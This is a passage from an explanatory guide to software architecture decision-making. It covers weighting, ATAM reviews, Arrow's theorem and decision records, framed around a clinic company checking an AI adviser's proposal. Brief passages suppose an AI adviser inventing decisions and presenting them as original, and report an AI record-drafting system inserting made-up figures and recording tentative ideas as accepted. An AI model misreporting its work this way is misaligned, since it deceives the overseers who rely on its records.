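For the clinic company, suppose the current system scores 20 for availability, 40 for ease of change and 90 for ease of operation, and that A takes two engineer-months and B takes eight. With the sales director's weights, B has the larger benefit, at 28 compared with 16 for A. But A has the larger return, at 16/2 = 8 compared with 28/8 = 3.5 for B.

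CBAM would rank A first, which makes sense for a manager filling a budget from a list of ten changes, because money saved on one can pay for another. But the clinic company has to choose one design, so it needs to decide whether 12 extra points are worth six extra engineer-months. It can't determine that from the two returns. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to make clear whether options exclude each other or can be combined. An adviser that quotes a return on investment for B should also give the benefit and the cost separately.

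### Weights need a range

A criterion's weight has meaning only relative to the range of levels it covers, but people often set weights by asking just how important each criterion is. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is very important to them, but it should have little weight in their choice if all the cars on their list are about equally safe.

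The same mistake can reverse the clinic company's decision. Suppose an analyst rescales the scores so that the worse option on each criterion gets 0 and the better one gets 100. A scores 0, 0 and 100, and B scores 100, 100 and 0. If the analyst keeps the night engineer's weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, B wins by 60 to 40. Before the rescaling, A won by 68 to 60 with the same designs and weights.

The error is keeping the old weights. On the original scales, the options differ by 20 points on availability, 40 on ease of change and 60 on ease of operation. Multiplying each gap by its old weight gives 8, 8 and 24. Dividing these by their total, 40, gives the correct weights for the new scales, which are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With these weights, A wins 60 to 40.

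In swing weighting, stakeholders avoid the problem by comparing ranges directly. They imagine a system at the worst level on every criterion and decide which criterion they would most like to move to its best level. They give that move, or swing, 100 points and rate the other swings against it. If the night engineer rates the swings in availability and ease of operation at 100 each and the swing in ease of change at 50, dividing by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

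An adviser's weights are incomplete unless the adviser also says what scores of 0 and 100 mean. For example, a weight of 0.4 for "ease of operation" is too vague to assess on its own. If the adviser adds that 0 is a three-hour repair and 100 is a ten-minute repair, the night engineer can argue with the weight.

The scores between the two ends matter too. In an example from the Government Analysis Function, raising a call centre's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. A straight line between scores of 0 and 100 would undervalue the first improvement and overvalue the second.

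### Limits that a good score cannot offset

A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. A third design might score 100 for availability, 100 for ease of change and 0 for ease of operation. With the sales director's weights, it would score 80 and beat both A and B, even if nobody at the company could repair it at night.

The usual remedy is to set minimum levels and remove any option that misses one before calculating totals. British government analysts rate options red, amber or green against each critical success factor and discard the red ones first. In the example, the separation of clinics is one of these minimums, which is why security has no weight. The Government Analysis Function warns against setting minimums too strictly, because an unnecessary one can rule out a good option.

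Much then depends on whether a scenario is a limit or a goal. A night repair under B is estimated to take 90 minutes, against the company's figure of 30. If 30 minutes is a limit, B is ruled out and the flip point of 0.28 no longer matters. If it is a goal, B loses points but could still win. The company has to decide which it is, so the adviser should ask, or at least state which it assumed.

If a stakeholder answers "it depends" when asked for a weight, that is another sign that a simple sum won't work. The engineers might say that ease of change is worth a lot if repairs are quick, but very little if they spend every week recovering from interrupted sleep. A simple sum assumes that the value of one criterion doesn't depend on the level of another. The Government Analysis Function recommends redefining the criteria in such cases, which is usually simpler than finding a more complicated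 formula.

### When an extra option changes the winner

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) is a popular method in which people compare criteria and options two at a time and turn the comparisons into weights and scores. Critics object that adding an option can reverse the order of two others. *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) gives an example with three equally weighted criteria, in which one option scores 0.47 and another 0.45. When an exact copy of the first option is added, the first option's score drops to 0.29 and the second's to 0.37.

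This happens because the calculation divides each score by the total for all options on that criterion. Adding a copy of an option raises the totals most on the criteria where that option is strong, so its strengths count for less.

The clinic company could run into this with a weight of 0.28 on ease of change, where the plain totals tie at 64. Dividing scores by their column totals puts A ahead by 0.505 to 0.495. If the adviser lists A twice, once with each of two equally good hosting companies, B beats both versions of A by 0.346 to 0.327, even though the choice of hosting company has nothing to do with B.

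AHP's defenders have two replies. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, point to the method's "ideal mode", which divides each option's score by the best option's score instead of by the total. Ishizaka and Siraj accept that this preserves the order, as long as nobody removes the best option or adds a better one. Saaty and colleagues also argue that some reversals are reasonable. For example, a woman who slightly prefers one of two hats may choose the other after the shop assistant finds a second copy of her favourite, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat.

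The hat example is convincing, but it doesn't apply to the clinic company, which gains nothing from having an unusual design. The company should want a method in which listing A twice makes no difference. Changing methods may not prevent reversals, since *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (2009) shows that they also occur in simple additive weighting and several other approaches. The totals of 68 and 60 are safe from reversal because each score refers to a fixed level, such as a ten-minute repair, rather than to the other designs on the list.

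Contradictory comparisons can also cause reversals. In another of Ishizaka and Siraj's examples, someone judges option b to be twice as good as option a, but the calculation ranks a first. Deleting a different option moves b to first place. The comparisons passed AHP's usual consistency check, with a ratio of 0.07 against a limit of 0.10, so an adviser that reports a passed check hasn't ruled out this problem.

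### Merging several people's rankings

The night engineer and the sales director each have a consistent set of weights. The company still needs one decision, and a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 limits how it can get there. Arrow proved that no rule for merging individual rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a few reasonable conditions. McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan (2017), in *Impossible by design?*, list five:

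- The rule works for any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Any option can win if people's rankings favour it.
- The group's ranking isn't simply one person's ranking.

Majority voting can fail to settle the choice. Suppose Option C keeps the single application but moves reminders into a separate service. The night engineer prefers A, then C, then B. The sales director wants the reminders isolated quickly and prefers C, then B, then A. The lead developer would rather split the whole system or leave it alone, and prefers B, then A, then C. Two of the three prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A, so whichever option the company picks, a majority would prefer another.

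Engineers disagree about how much Arrow's theorem matters to them. According to McComb and colleagues, Hazelrigg argued from 1996 onwards that the theorem covers every decision with several criteria or several decision makers. On that view, it applies even to one person weighing three criteria, because each criterion acts like a voter. Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, reply that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering design, because engineers compare degrees of preference and Arrow's voters supply only rankings.

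The clinic company's scores support Scott and Antonsson on this point. If each criterion had one vote, B would win two to one because it is better on availability and ease of change. But that count ignores A's 60-point lead on ease of operation. The night engineer has a coherent reason to choose A once the sizes of the gaps are included.

Their reply works less well between people. The company can measure repair time in minutes, but it has no way to compare the engineer's lost sleep with the director's lost contract. McComb and colleagues sensibly say that the theorem applies while a team still disagrees about its criteria and their importance, and stops applying once the team has agreed on them. The clinic company has agreed on criteria but not on weights, so the theorem still partly applies.

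Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, examined the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. Under this rule, a third option can affect how the group ranks the other two. They call the theoretical consequences "devastating" but doubt that the practical ones are. Some have concluded from Arrow's theorem that a single person must make design decisions. *Do design decisions depend on “dictators”?* examines that conclusion and argues that the axiomatic and practical approaches can be combined.

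A stated flip point helps here because it reduces the dispute to one question about two options. If everyone accepts the scores and a weight of 0.4 on availability, each person only has to decide whether ease of change deserves a weight above 0.28. Arrow's result doesn't apply to a choice between two options, so the company can take a majority vote without producing cyclic preferences.

Voting is also safer than averaging the weights. McComb and colleagues point out that members of a small design team may know each other's preferences well enough to gain by misreporting their own, although nobody had yet demonstrated this in design teams. Suppose three people honestly favour weights of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 on ease of change. The average is 0.25, so A wins. If the third person claims 0.6, the average rises to 0.33 and B wins. In a vote, A wins by two to one whether or not the third person exaggerates.

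## Finding risks and tradeoffs in an architecture review

Voting on weights only works if people accept the scores. The clinic company has little reason yet to accept Option B's scores of 80 for availability or 30 for ease of operation, since it has only the adviser's word for them. An architecture review examines the design decisions behind such scores. In ATAM, evaluators from outside the project ask the architect how the design would respond to the highest-priority scenarios. They then report, without grading the design, where it looks weak, where it looks sound, and which decisions help one quality attribute while harming another.

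### The nine steps

According to the ATAM report by Kazman and colleagues, a review usually has two phases. In the first, one to three evaluators spend about a day with the architect and one or two other people who know the project well, such as its manager. Over the next several weeks, the architect fills gaps in the documentation. In the second phase, a larger group meets for two days. Some reviews have involved three to five stakeholders, and others 40 or 50.

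The steps are as follows:

1. The lead evaluator explains the method and what it will produce.
2. The project manager presents the business goals and constraints in about 45 minutes.
3. The architect presents the design in about an hour.
4. The architect names the main design approaches, such as a standby database or a message queue, without analysing them yet.
5. The evaluators, architect, manager and customer representatives build the utility tree.
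6. The evaluators analyse the approaches that the top-ranked scenarios depend on.
7. All the stakeholders propose more scenarios and vote on them.
8. The evaluators repeat the analysis for the scenarios with the most votes.
9. The evaluators present their findings to everyone.

Most of the detailed work happens in step 6. The architect points out each component and connection involved in a scenario, and the evaluators ask questions suited to the quality attribute. For a standby database, they would ask how the system detects a failure, how long the standby takes to become a working replacement, and how the other programs are notified to use it. The evaluators do a rough calculation from the architect's answers and record any missing answer as a finding.

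Step 8 checks step 6, and the evaluators hope to find few new problems. If the wider group's scenarios do expose new ones, the utility tree was incomplete and the evaluators return to step 4.

At the clinic company, the AI adviser would answer the questions in the architect's place. Human architects often reply that they haven't made a decision yet, which is useful to know. An AI adviser might instead invent a decision and describe it as if it had always been part of the design. The company should save the written proposal before the review and treat any answer that isn't in it as a new decision.

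### What the evaluators write down

A *risk* is a design decision that may cause trouble, or an important decision that nobody has made. Under B, nobody has decided how an engineer would follow one booking through several services. An error that appears in one service may have started in another, so a night repair could take 90 minutes instead of 30. Kazman and colleagues want evaluators to record the decision, its effect on the quality attribute and the reasoning that connects them.

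A *non-risk* is a sound decision, recorded with the assumptions it relies on. B sends reminders through a queue, so patients can still book if the reminder program stops. If the queue can hold a million messages and bookings add at most 60 a second, it would take over four and a half hours to fill, so the decision is a non-risk as long as someone restarts the program within that time. If the company later lets reminder faults wait until Monday, the evaluators need to re-examine the decision.

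A *sensitivity point* is a design decision that strongly affects whether a system achieves one quality attribute. Suppose B's standby database needs 40 seconds to take over once the monitoring program declares the main one dead. Whether B meets the 60-second limit then depends on how long the program waits before declaring it dead. A 10-second wait gives a recovery time of 50 seconds, but a 30-second wait gives 70. The same setting can be a risk at one value and a non-risk at another, and the evaluators should decide which it is by the end of the review.

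A *tradeoff point* is a design decision that helps some quality attributes and harms others. The number of services in B is an example. With more services, the company can add capacity more selectively, but the night engineer has more places to look for a fault.

A *risk theme* summarises several related risks and connects them to a business goal. Suppose the evaluators also find that nobody has been assigned to receive alerts from the queue, and that the engineers have never practised switching to the standby. These findings, together with the difficulty of following a booking, suggest that the proposal neglects how six people would run the system. This neglect threatens the sales director's promise that bookings will never stop, and a manager can understand the theme without knowing what a message queue is.

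### An example from a battlefield system

Kazman and colleagues show how such findings arise in a review of a system for directing army troops. One Commander computer served up to 25 Soldier computers over a shared radio link that carried 9,600 bits a second. One Soldier computer was the Commander's backup. If it took over, no other computer would replace it as backup, so two failures could stop the whole system.

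The evaluators estimated how long a Soldier computer would need to collect the data for its new role. It needed 280 kilobits of mission plans and 66 of environmental data. It also needed 18 kilobits of orders, 12 of location and status data, and 42 of inventory from each of the other 24 Soldiers. At 9.6 kilobits a second,

time = (280 + 66 + 24 × (18 + 12 + 42)) / 9.6 ≈ 216 seconds

Nobody had set a limit for this changeover, so the evaluators used the 300-second limit for starting the system. They estimated that increasing the number of Soldiers from 25 to 35 would add about 90 seconds and exceed the limit. But by their own figures, each extra Soldier adds 72/9.6 = 7.5 seconds, so ten more would add 75 seconds and bring the total to 291, just within the limit. Both totals are close enough to the limit to be a concern, but an overseer should check the arithmetic in a review as well as in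 the advice.

The number of backups was a tradeoff point. More backups would let the system survive more failures, but keeping each one up to date used about 1 per cent of the radio link, before counting acknowledgements and repeated messages. The evaluators also noticed that the Commander and its only backup exchanged far more data than any other pair. Adding backups would hide this pattern, which an enemy could otherwise use to find and attack both computers without decrypting any messages.

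The contractor had mainly worried about changes to message formats, and proposed no performance or availability scenarios at the first meeting. The requirements had been public for over two years and didn't include an availability requirement. This is a persuasive example of what a review can find, but it is one case, chosen by the people who developed the method.

### Turning findings into a score

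After the battlefield review, the contractor received a detailed report with three possible ways to add backups, but no numerical score. Kazman and colleagues don't try to predict precisely how a system will perform, because an early design contains too little information. In *Recommended Best Industrial Practice for Software Architecture Evaluation*, Abowd, Bass and colleagues (1997) call the word "evaluation" premature because it implies measurement on a scale, which was rare in architecture.

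Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, describe a standard that treats analysing an architecture, assessing its value and combining the results as separate tasks. ATAM mostly does the analysis. To get a score, an overseer would have to decide how severe each finding is, how strong the evidence for it is, and what total is too high.

Suppose the clinic company rates each risk's severity from 1 to 10 and the evidence for it from 0 to 1, multiplies the two, and rejects any design whose risks add up to more than 15.

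| Risk in Option B | Severity | Evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A night repair takes 90 minutes | 8 | 0.5 (an engineer's estimate) | 4 |
| The database takes 70 seconds to recover | 5 | 1.0 (timed on test machines) | 5 |
| Nobody receives alerts from the queue | 4 | 1.0 (confirmed with the engineers) | 4 |

B's total is 13, so it passes. If the engineers rehearse a night repair and confirm that it takes 90 minutes, the evidence for that risk rises to 1.0, the total rises to 17, and B fails even though its design hasn't changed. Under this formula, a company gets a better score if it avoids testing suspected risks, and so does an adviser that offers little evidence about the weaknesses of its own proposal.

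The total also doesn't show how hard each risk is to fix. The slow database recovery has the largest product in the table, but the engineers can fix it by changing one setting. Making night repairs three times faster might take months. A tradeoff point is even harder to include in the total because its severity depends on the weights, which the night engineer and the sales director disagree about.

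Comparing the totals for A and B could also be misleading. If the evaluators spent two days on B and an hour on A, they would probably find more risks in B just because they looked for longer. It makes more sense to keep the findings as a list and reject a design only if a finding shows that it falls below one of the company's minimum levels.

The overseer can use the findings to judge the advice, not just the design. If the evaluators find eight serious risks and the written advice had already disclosed six, the disclosure rate is 6/8. That rate is useful evidence about the adviser if the evaluators' list is reliable.

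### Would another team find the same risks?

*Risk Themes Discovered Through Architecture Evaluations* (Bass, Nord and colleagues, 2006) contains the largest collection of findings on this topic. It analyses the final reports of 18 ATAM reviews dated between 2000 and 2005, which contained 99 risk themes. Twelve of the systems reviewed were for the US Department of Defense, two were for another government agency and four were commercial.

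Bass and colleagues classified 57 of the themes as risks of omission, in which the project had failed to do something, such as model its performance. Another 25 were risks of commission, which came from a questionable decision, and 17 were neither. Boeing applied the same rules to 28 themes from its own ATAM reviews and counted 16 omissions, 11 commissions and one that was neither. Omissions were the most common type in both collections, which makes the pattern more believable. For the clinic company, this means that checking every sentence of the advice isn't enough, because the advice may leave out something important, such as a plan for night repairs.

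Two people sorted the 99 themes into these classes and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were sorting themes that the evaluators had already found, so the figure doesn't show that two teams reviewing the same system would find the same risks.

Kazman and colleagues give repeatability as a reason for having a structured method, but their report doesn't compare two teams on the same architecture, and neither do Bass and colleagues' study or the cost surveys and experiments discussed below. There is some reason to expect two teams to find different risks. Bass and colleagues say that evaluators tend to look for problems in their own fields, and that their teams often included performance experts. Performance was among the most common subjects of the risk themes. In the earlier experiments, individuals also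 varied a lot in the scenarios they wrote.

Bass and colleagues found no relation between a system's business goals and its risk themes for performance, the only goal they tested. Performance themes appeared in eight of the ten reviews where performance was a business goal and in five of the eight where it wasn't. They found no pattern by type of system either. This is a reason not to skip the review and guess a system's risks from its type, although 18 reviews are too few to rule out a modest relation. The sample also wasn't random, because someone had to think each system was worth the cost of a review.

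The clinic company could run a small test of repeatability itself by having two pairs of engineers review B separately. Suppose one pair finds ten risks and the other finds eight, with four on both lists, making 14 different risks in all. If the pairs worked independently and every risk was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, which leaves about six that neither pair found. The real number would probably be higher, because both pairs are likely to notice the obvious risks and miss the obscure ones. An overlap of only four would be a good reason not to treat either list as an answer key for grading the adviser.

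### Evidence on costs and benefits

AT&T had the longest record among the companies that Abowd and colleagues brought together for two workshops. It had done about 300 full reviews, on projects of at least 700 staff days. Project managers estimated that a review took 70 staff days on average and reduced project costs by 10 per cent. The net saving on a project of *P* staff days is therefore 0.1*P* − 70 staff days, which is zero when *P* is 700.

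For the clinic company, a 70-day review would take 54 days more than it saved. B needs about eight engineer-months, or 160 working days, so a 10 per cent saving would save only 16 days. Reviews with SAAM, ATAM's simpler predecessor, took 14 days on systems of 5,000 to 100,000 lines of code, so one would save roughly as much time as it took if the same percentage applied. The percentage might not apply, because a shorter review could find less and AT&T's projects were much larger.

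The 10 per cent is also what managers believed they had saved, with no comparison to similar projects that had skipped the review. Abowd and colleagues give more concrete examples, including an analysis showing that a planned electronic funds transfer system could handle only 50 billion dollars a night, half of what it needed to. A finding like that is easy to check and obviously valuable, but participants with a professional interest in reviews chose the examples.

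*The Impact of Conducting ATAM Evaluations on Army Programs* (Nord, Bergey and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 12 US Army programmes that had held 11 ATAM reviews and five Quality Attribute Workshops (the scenario-gathering sessions described earlier) between 2002 and 2007. All 12 said they understood their requirements, design decisions and risks better afterwards. Eight reported a better architecture, and six of ten reported a better system. Six of the 12 said the methods had cost less than their usual techniques, but only a minority expected overall savings in cost or time.

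These results are encouraging evidence that reviews improve understanding, but much weaker evidence that they improve the finished systems. The survey had no comparison group, and the Software Engineering Institute was studying the effects of its own methods. Abowd and colleagues point out that a system can turn out badly even after a successful review, because poor implementation or management can spoil a good architecture. By the same reasoning, a good system doesn't prove that its review helped.

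Bass and colleagues' risk categories overlap with a published list of reasons why software projects fail, including unrealistic goals and badly defined requirements. This suggests that evaluators look at the right kinds of problem, but it doesn't show that projects with more of these risks later failed more often.

Controlled experiments can measure results directly, though only on small tasks. Gonzalez Huerta (2013) compared ATAM with QuaDAI, a method that uses stored expert knowledge to help novices choose design patterns. The analysis covered 28 students. Each used one method on a car's anti-lock braking system and the other on an emergency notification app, choosing among four patterns for each system. Effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was how close the improved design came to the best attainable one.

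The average was 0.68 with QuaDAI and 0.63 with ATAM, which wasn't a significant difference. QuaDAI took 25 minutes compared with 31 for ATAM, and students found it easier to use. One of QuaDAI's authors had trained the students in both methods, which may have helped QuaDAI's results.

Later results favoured QuaDAI more clearly. *Validating a model-driven software architecture evaluation and improvement method* (González Huerta, Insfrán Pelozo and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments in which 92 students produced better designs in less time with QuaDAI. *Evaluating software architecture evaluation methods* (2017) describes a replication with 16 practitioners, who also produced better designs with QuaDAI but were no more efficient with it and found it no easier to use.

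In the 2013 experiment, students worked alone for about half an hour, so no wider group of stakeholders could point out a forgotten concern. The score also measured how well they improved a design, whereas ATAM is for locating risks and leaves the solutions to others. The results therefore don't show that ATAM reviews don't work, but the experiments do suggest that novices get more help from stored knowledge about specific patterns than from a general procedure.

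### Skilled evaluators and shorter reviews

A review needs people who can recognise a weak answer, and even large organisations may lack them. Blanchette and Bergey (2010) report in *Architecture-Centric Army Acquisition* that Army managers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 felt their own staff weren't skilled enough to evaluate software architectures. Clemson University's *Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM)* states that an organisation that wants to use the method has to hire the Software Engineering Institute or train and license its own people.

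Kazman and colleagues try to reduce this dependence with question lists, templates and standard agendas. These make it harder to forget an obvious question, but the evaluators still have to judge the answers. Kazman and colleagues admit that any such method is a "garbage-in-garbage-out" process, and they describe poor documentation as the greatest obstacle to a productive review. The battlefield review, for example, began with two pages of diagrams that didn't correspond clearly to the software.

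Abowd and colleagues recommend choosing evaluators from elsewhere in the company and rotating them, so that no project loses its best designers for long. A company with six engineers has no other teams to draw from, but it could borrow an experienced engineer from another firm for a day.

Most organisations seem to do less than the full procedure. In a survey reported in *Software Architecture Review* (2009), respondents mostly relied on informal reviews based on experience and rarely used independent reviewers. Some structured methods fall between an informal chat and a three-day ATAM. *Evaluating an Architecture*, by Bass, Clements and Kazman, includes Lightweight Architecture Evaluation as a separate option. InformIT's *Evaluating Software Architectures* lists ARID, a hybrid of ATAM and another kind of design review that begins with a rehearsal. *Pattern-Based Architecture Reviews* (Harrison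 and Avgeriou, 2012) describes reviews organised around known design patterns.

The clinic company could manage with a one-day review, because it already has its scenarios and utility tree. The borrowed engineer would lead, and the night engineer, the lead developer and the sales director would attend. They would trace three scenarios through B: the database failure, the growth to 600 requests a second and the night repair. They would question the adviser, check its answers against the saved proposal and write down the findings. This would take four person-days. The meetings alone in a full ATAM would take 24 person-days if the company sent four people to the first day and ten to each of the other two.

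The company would mainly lose the wider stakeholder round. It could recover some of this by phoning two or three clinic receptionists beforehand and asking what would cause them the most trouble on a Monday morning.

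## Writing the decision down so that it can be checked

In its one-day review, the clinic company checks the adviser's answers against a saved proposal. Software architects have a standard form for such a document, called a decision record or architecture decision record (ADR). It briefly describes a decision's context, the choice made and its consequences.

### From four headings to a fuller record

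Michael Nygard popularised the short form in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He worried that newcomers who find an old decision without its reasons can only blindly accept or blindly reverse it. Van Heesch's thesis *Architecture Decisions* (2012) describes an old German building that an architect was converting into living space. Its walls were up to a metre thick, and iron rods ran through the inside. This made sense only to someone who knew that the building had been a silo, and that the walls and rods had held in tons of linseed.

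Nygard's record is one or two pages long and has four parts below its title:

- The context describes the forces at play in neutral language, including political and social ones.
- The decision is a full sentence that begins "We will".
- The status is "proposed" until the stakeholders agree, then "accepted", and perhaps later "superseded".
- The consequences include the bad and neutral ones as well as the good ones.

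A team that reverses a decision keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. If the clinic company did this with AI advice, a new answer from the adviser couldn't replace an old one unnoticed.

Nygard's format has no dedicated place for the options a team rejected. *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (2022) describes a template that grew partly out of Nygard's and adds a comparison of the options, with arguments for and against each. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) describes Nygard's format as popular because it is easy to adopt, but less expressive for decisions of medium or high complexity.

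In *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026), 33 students wrote one record with each template, a week apart. Nygard's template had a median score of about 0.8, compared with 0.7 for MADR. The score combined measures such as writing time, how often students consulted the instructions, and whether they would recommend the template, but it didn't cover whether a reader could find a mistake in the finished record. Some students thought MADR explained the reasons better but took more work. An AI adviser can fill in the longer template in seconds, so for AI advice the overseer's reading time matters more than the writing time.

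### The clinic company's record, written twice

Suppose the adviser first writes a thin record under Nygard's headings. The overseer sends it back, and the adviser writes a full one.

| Part | Thin record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The system must be reliable and keep up with growth. | Six engineers run one application and one database. The peak load is 200 requests a second, and the sales team forecasts 600 within a year. Patient data must stay in the country. |
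| Options | None listed | A: one application and a standby database. B: separate services, a message queue and a standby database. C: like A, but with reminders in a separate service. |
| Decision | We will adopt a modern, service-based architecture. | We will build B. |
| Reasons | None listed | The weights are 0.4 for availability, 0.4 for ease of change and 0.2 for ease of operation. B scores 80, 80 and 30, a total of 70. A scores 60, 40 and 90, a total of 58. With availability held at 0.4, A wins if ease of change has a weight below 0.28. We reject C because one application could not handle the forecast booking load. |
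| Consequences | Reliability and flexibility will improve. | Patients can book while the reminder program is down. B takes eight engineer-months and A takes two. A night repair under B takes about 90 minutes (an engineer's estimate), and the goal is 30. |
| Assumptions | None listed | If the load reaches 600, A will need fifteen more engineer-months of rebuilding. |
| Status | Accepted | Proposed |

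The thin record has something under all four of Nygard's headings, but the overseer can do little with it except object to what is missing. Its status is also wrong, because the company hasn't accepted anything yet.

With the full record, the overseer can recalculate both totals and the flip point, ask the sales team about the forecast, and ask the night engineer whether 30 minutes is a goal or a limit. The overseer can also see that the adviser scored A and B but dismissed C in one sentence. A load test at 600 requests a second could disprove the claim behind that dismissal. If it did, the fifteen months of rebuilding under A would be doubtful too.

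Listing the constraints also shows that the adviser wrote that patient data must stay in the country but did not say where the queue would run. Later reviewers could check a dated prediction, such as the repair time expected six months after launch, against what happened.

The full record could still be wrong, and its numbers make it look more reliable than it may be. The phrase "an engineer's estimate" is therefore especially useful, because the overseer can ask that engineer about the figure. The six scores have no source, so the overseer should ask for one before relying on the totals.

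### Reviewing one decision at a time

An ATAM review tests a whole design against scenarios. *Decision-Centric Architecture Reviews* (van Heesch, Eloranta and colleagues, 2014) proposes examining individual decisions instead. Reviewers list the forces for and against each decision and ask whether those for it still outweigh those against it. A force is anything that pushes an architect towards or away from a solution, such as a cost, a law or the team's experience. In an example from van Heesch's thesis, which contains a draft of the article, an architect considers keeping a database in memory. Faster responses and experience with such databases favour the idea, while lower reliability and the cost of backup power count against it.

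The review begins with short presentations on the business and the architecture. The reviewers list the decisions they notice and draw a diagram showing which ones depend on which. Each participant then distributes 100 points among the decisions, and the group keeps the seven to ten with the most points. The company's staff write up each of these with its alternatives and forces, and everyone looks for further forces against it. After 15 to 20 minutes of discussion, each person votes that the decision is good, acceptable or in need of reconsideration, and gives a reason.

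The thesis reports three such reviews of industrial control systems at a Finnish company. On average, the participants listed 21 decisions and evaluated seven. The draft article says a full review takes under five person-days, but its averages of 50 hours for the reviewers and 23 for the company's staff add up to about nine eight-hour days.

The method suits single pieces of AI advice quite well. An engineer often asks an adviser about one decision, and even a company with six engineers can spare 20 minutes to discuss it. The discussion can also bring up forces that the adviser could not have known about, such as the departure in the spring of the only engineer who has run a message queue before.

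Advice often bundles decisions together, which makes them harder to check. At the clinic company, the queue makes sense only if the company splits the application. People reviewing the queue alone might vote it "good" because patients can book while reminders are down, even if the split was a mistake. The company should use the dependency diagram to find the decision that the others depend on, and review that one first.

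An AI adviser can produce twenty forces in favour of B as easily as three, and a long list can look like a strong case. The votes don't solve this, since the sales director may vote "good" and the night engineer "reconsider" because they still disagree about the weights. The written reasons for the votes are more useful than the count, because they show whether people disagree about a fact or a priority.

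### Whether teams keep records, and whether records help

Many teams that start keeping decision records write only a few. Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023), in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, found that about half of the GitHub repositories with decision records had only one to five. They interpret this as a sign that teams had tried the records without fully adopting them. *Context Matters* (2026), a study of AI-written records, suggests that many teams gave up after a pilot. But some of these projects may have had few decisions worth recording.

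*Architecture Decision Records* (Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,800 records from 921 repositories and found that teams had created about 63 per cent of them with the status "accepted" or an equivalent. These records may explain the reasons for a decision well, but they don't show a proposal that people could have challenged. The study also found mostly small correlations between features of the records, such as length, and measures of project quality.

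A controlled experiment gives better evidence of a benefit. In *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (2006), Falessi, Cantone and Becker asked 50 master's students to revisit design decisions for a hospital system after its requirements had changed. Each student had the documented reasons for one decision and only the earlier choice for another. Students made the correct choice 86 per cent of the time with the reasons and 64 per cent without them. They took about as long either way.

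The students then met in teams of five. The team results were correct in 67 per cent of cases with documented reasons and 11 per cent without. Each team result combined five linked decisions, which probably explains why the second figure is so low. If five people each independently have a 64 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.64⁵, or about 11 per cent.

"Correct" meant the option that participants chose most often, although this always matched the researchers' judgement of the most useful option. The documentation was also much fuller than Nygard's four parts, giving the importance of each goal and how well each option met it, much like the weights and scores in the clinic company's full record. When requirements change, a reader can update the importance of the goals and keep the scores for the options. In a training session, writing such a record took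 17 minutes on average and updating it took three.

The experiment therefore supports recording weights and scores, at least compared with recording no reasons. It doesn't show that a record with little detail would help.

### AI systems that write and check records

If teams don't keep records because it takes too much effort, AI could remove much of that effort. *GADR* (Da Silva and Gama, 2026) describes a system that drafts records from meeting transcripts. Its AI agents extract possible decisions, criticise and revise the list, look up related material, and write a draft in Nygard's format. Da Silva and Gama tested it on five meetings, four of student teams and one of senior researchers. Senior architects listed 23 decisions in the transcripts, and the system's 17 drafts covered about 18 of them.

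Some drafts included things that nobody had said. In a record for an online game, GADR wrote that the network should support "500 concurrent connections and 5000+ Daily Active Users", figures it had taken from another project's record. It also sometimes recorded a tentative idea as an accepted decision. Da Silva and Gama relied on human ratings because automatic scores mainly measure similarity of wording. Students found the drafts clear and complete in 51 of 55 evaluations, but a record can be clear and complete and still contain an invented number.

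If the clinic company drafted its record this way, it should keep the transcript, require a source for every figure, and leave the status as "proposed" until a named person changes it.

After the company accepts a record, its engineers may still write code that doesn't follow it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites research showing that teams often define architectural rules but rarely test them. AI may make such testing less work. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) used four small open models to check 980 decision records from 109 projects. The models judged whether the code followed each decision, violated it or didn't provide enough information to tell. On 305 decisions that people also checked, the models' accuracy ranged from 83 to 91 per cent.

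The most accurate model found 88 per cent of the violations but recognised only 69 per cent of the cases that could not be settled from the code. Decisions about infrastructure and deployment accounted for 42 per cent of the 92 cases with errors. Su and colleagues told the models to count a decision as violated if they found no trace of it in the code, but by default each model received only the five most relevant snippets of code. Some reported violations could therefore be cases where the search missed the relevant code.

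At the clinic company, such a model could probably determine from the code whether two services write to the same database, but the code wouldn't show whether anyone answers the queue's alerts at night. The record would be easier to check if each claim came with a note on whether to verify it in the code, with a test or by asking someone.

### When the stated reasons did not produce the advice

The adviser's reasons for B may not be what led it to recommend B. It might favour services because its training data included many articles praising them, and then write a plausible argument about weights. *Improving Software Design Reasoning*, a study of student and professional design teams, points out that designers can also write a rationale afterwards to fit a decision they made by instinct.

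Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this on choices much like the clinic company's. In their software problems, a model chose between two options for a small team. Each option had a low, medium or high rating for capability, ease of adoption, reliability and maintainability, and neither option dominated the other. Freedman and Toni fitted the following formula to each model's choices:

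log-odds of choosing the first option = *b₀* + *b₁d₁* + *b₂d₂* + *b₃d₃* + *b₄d₄*

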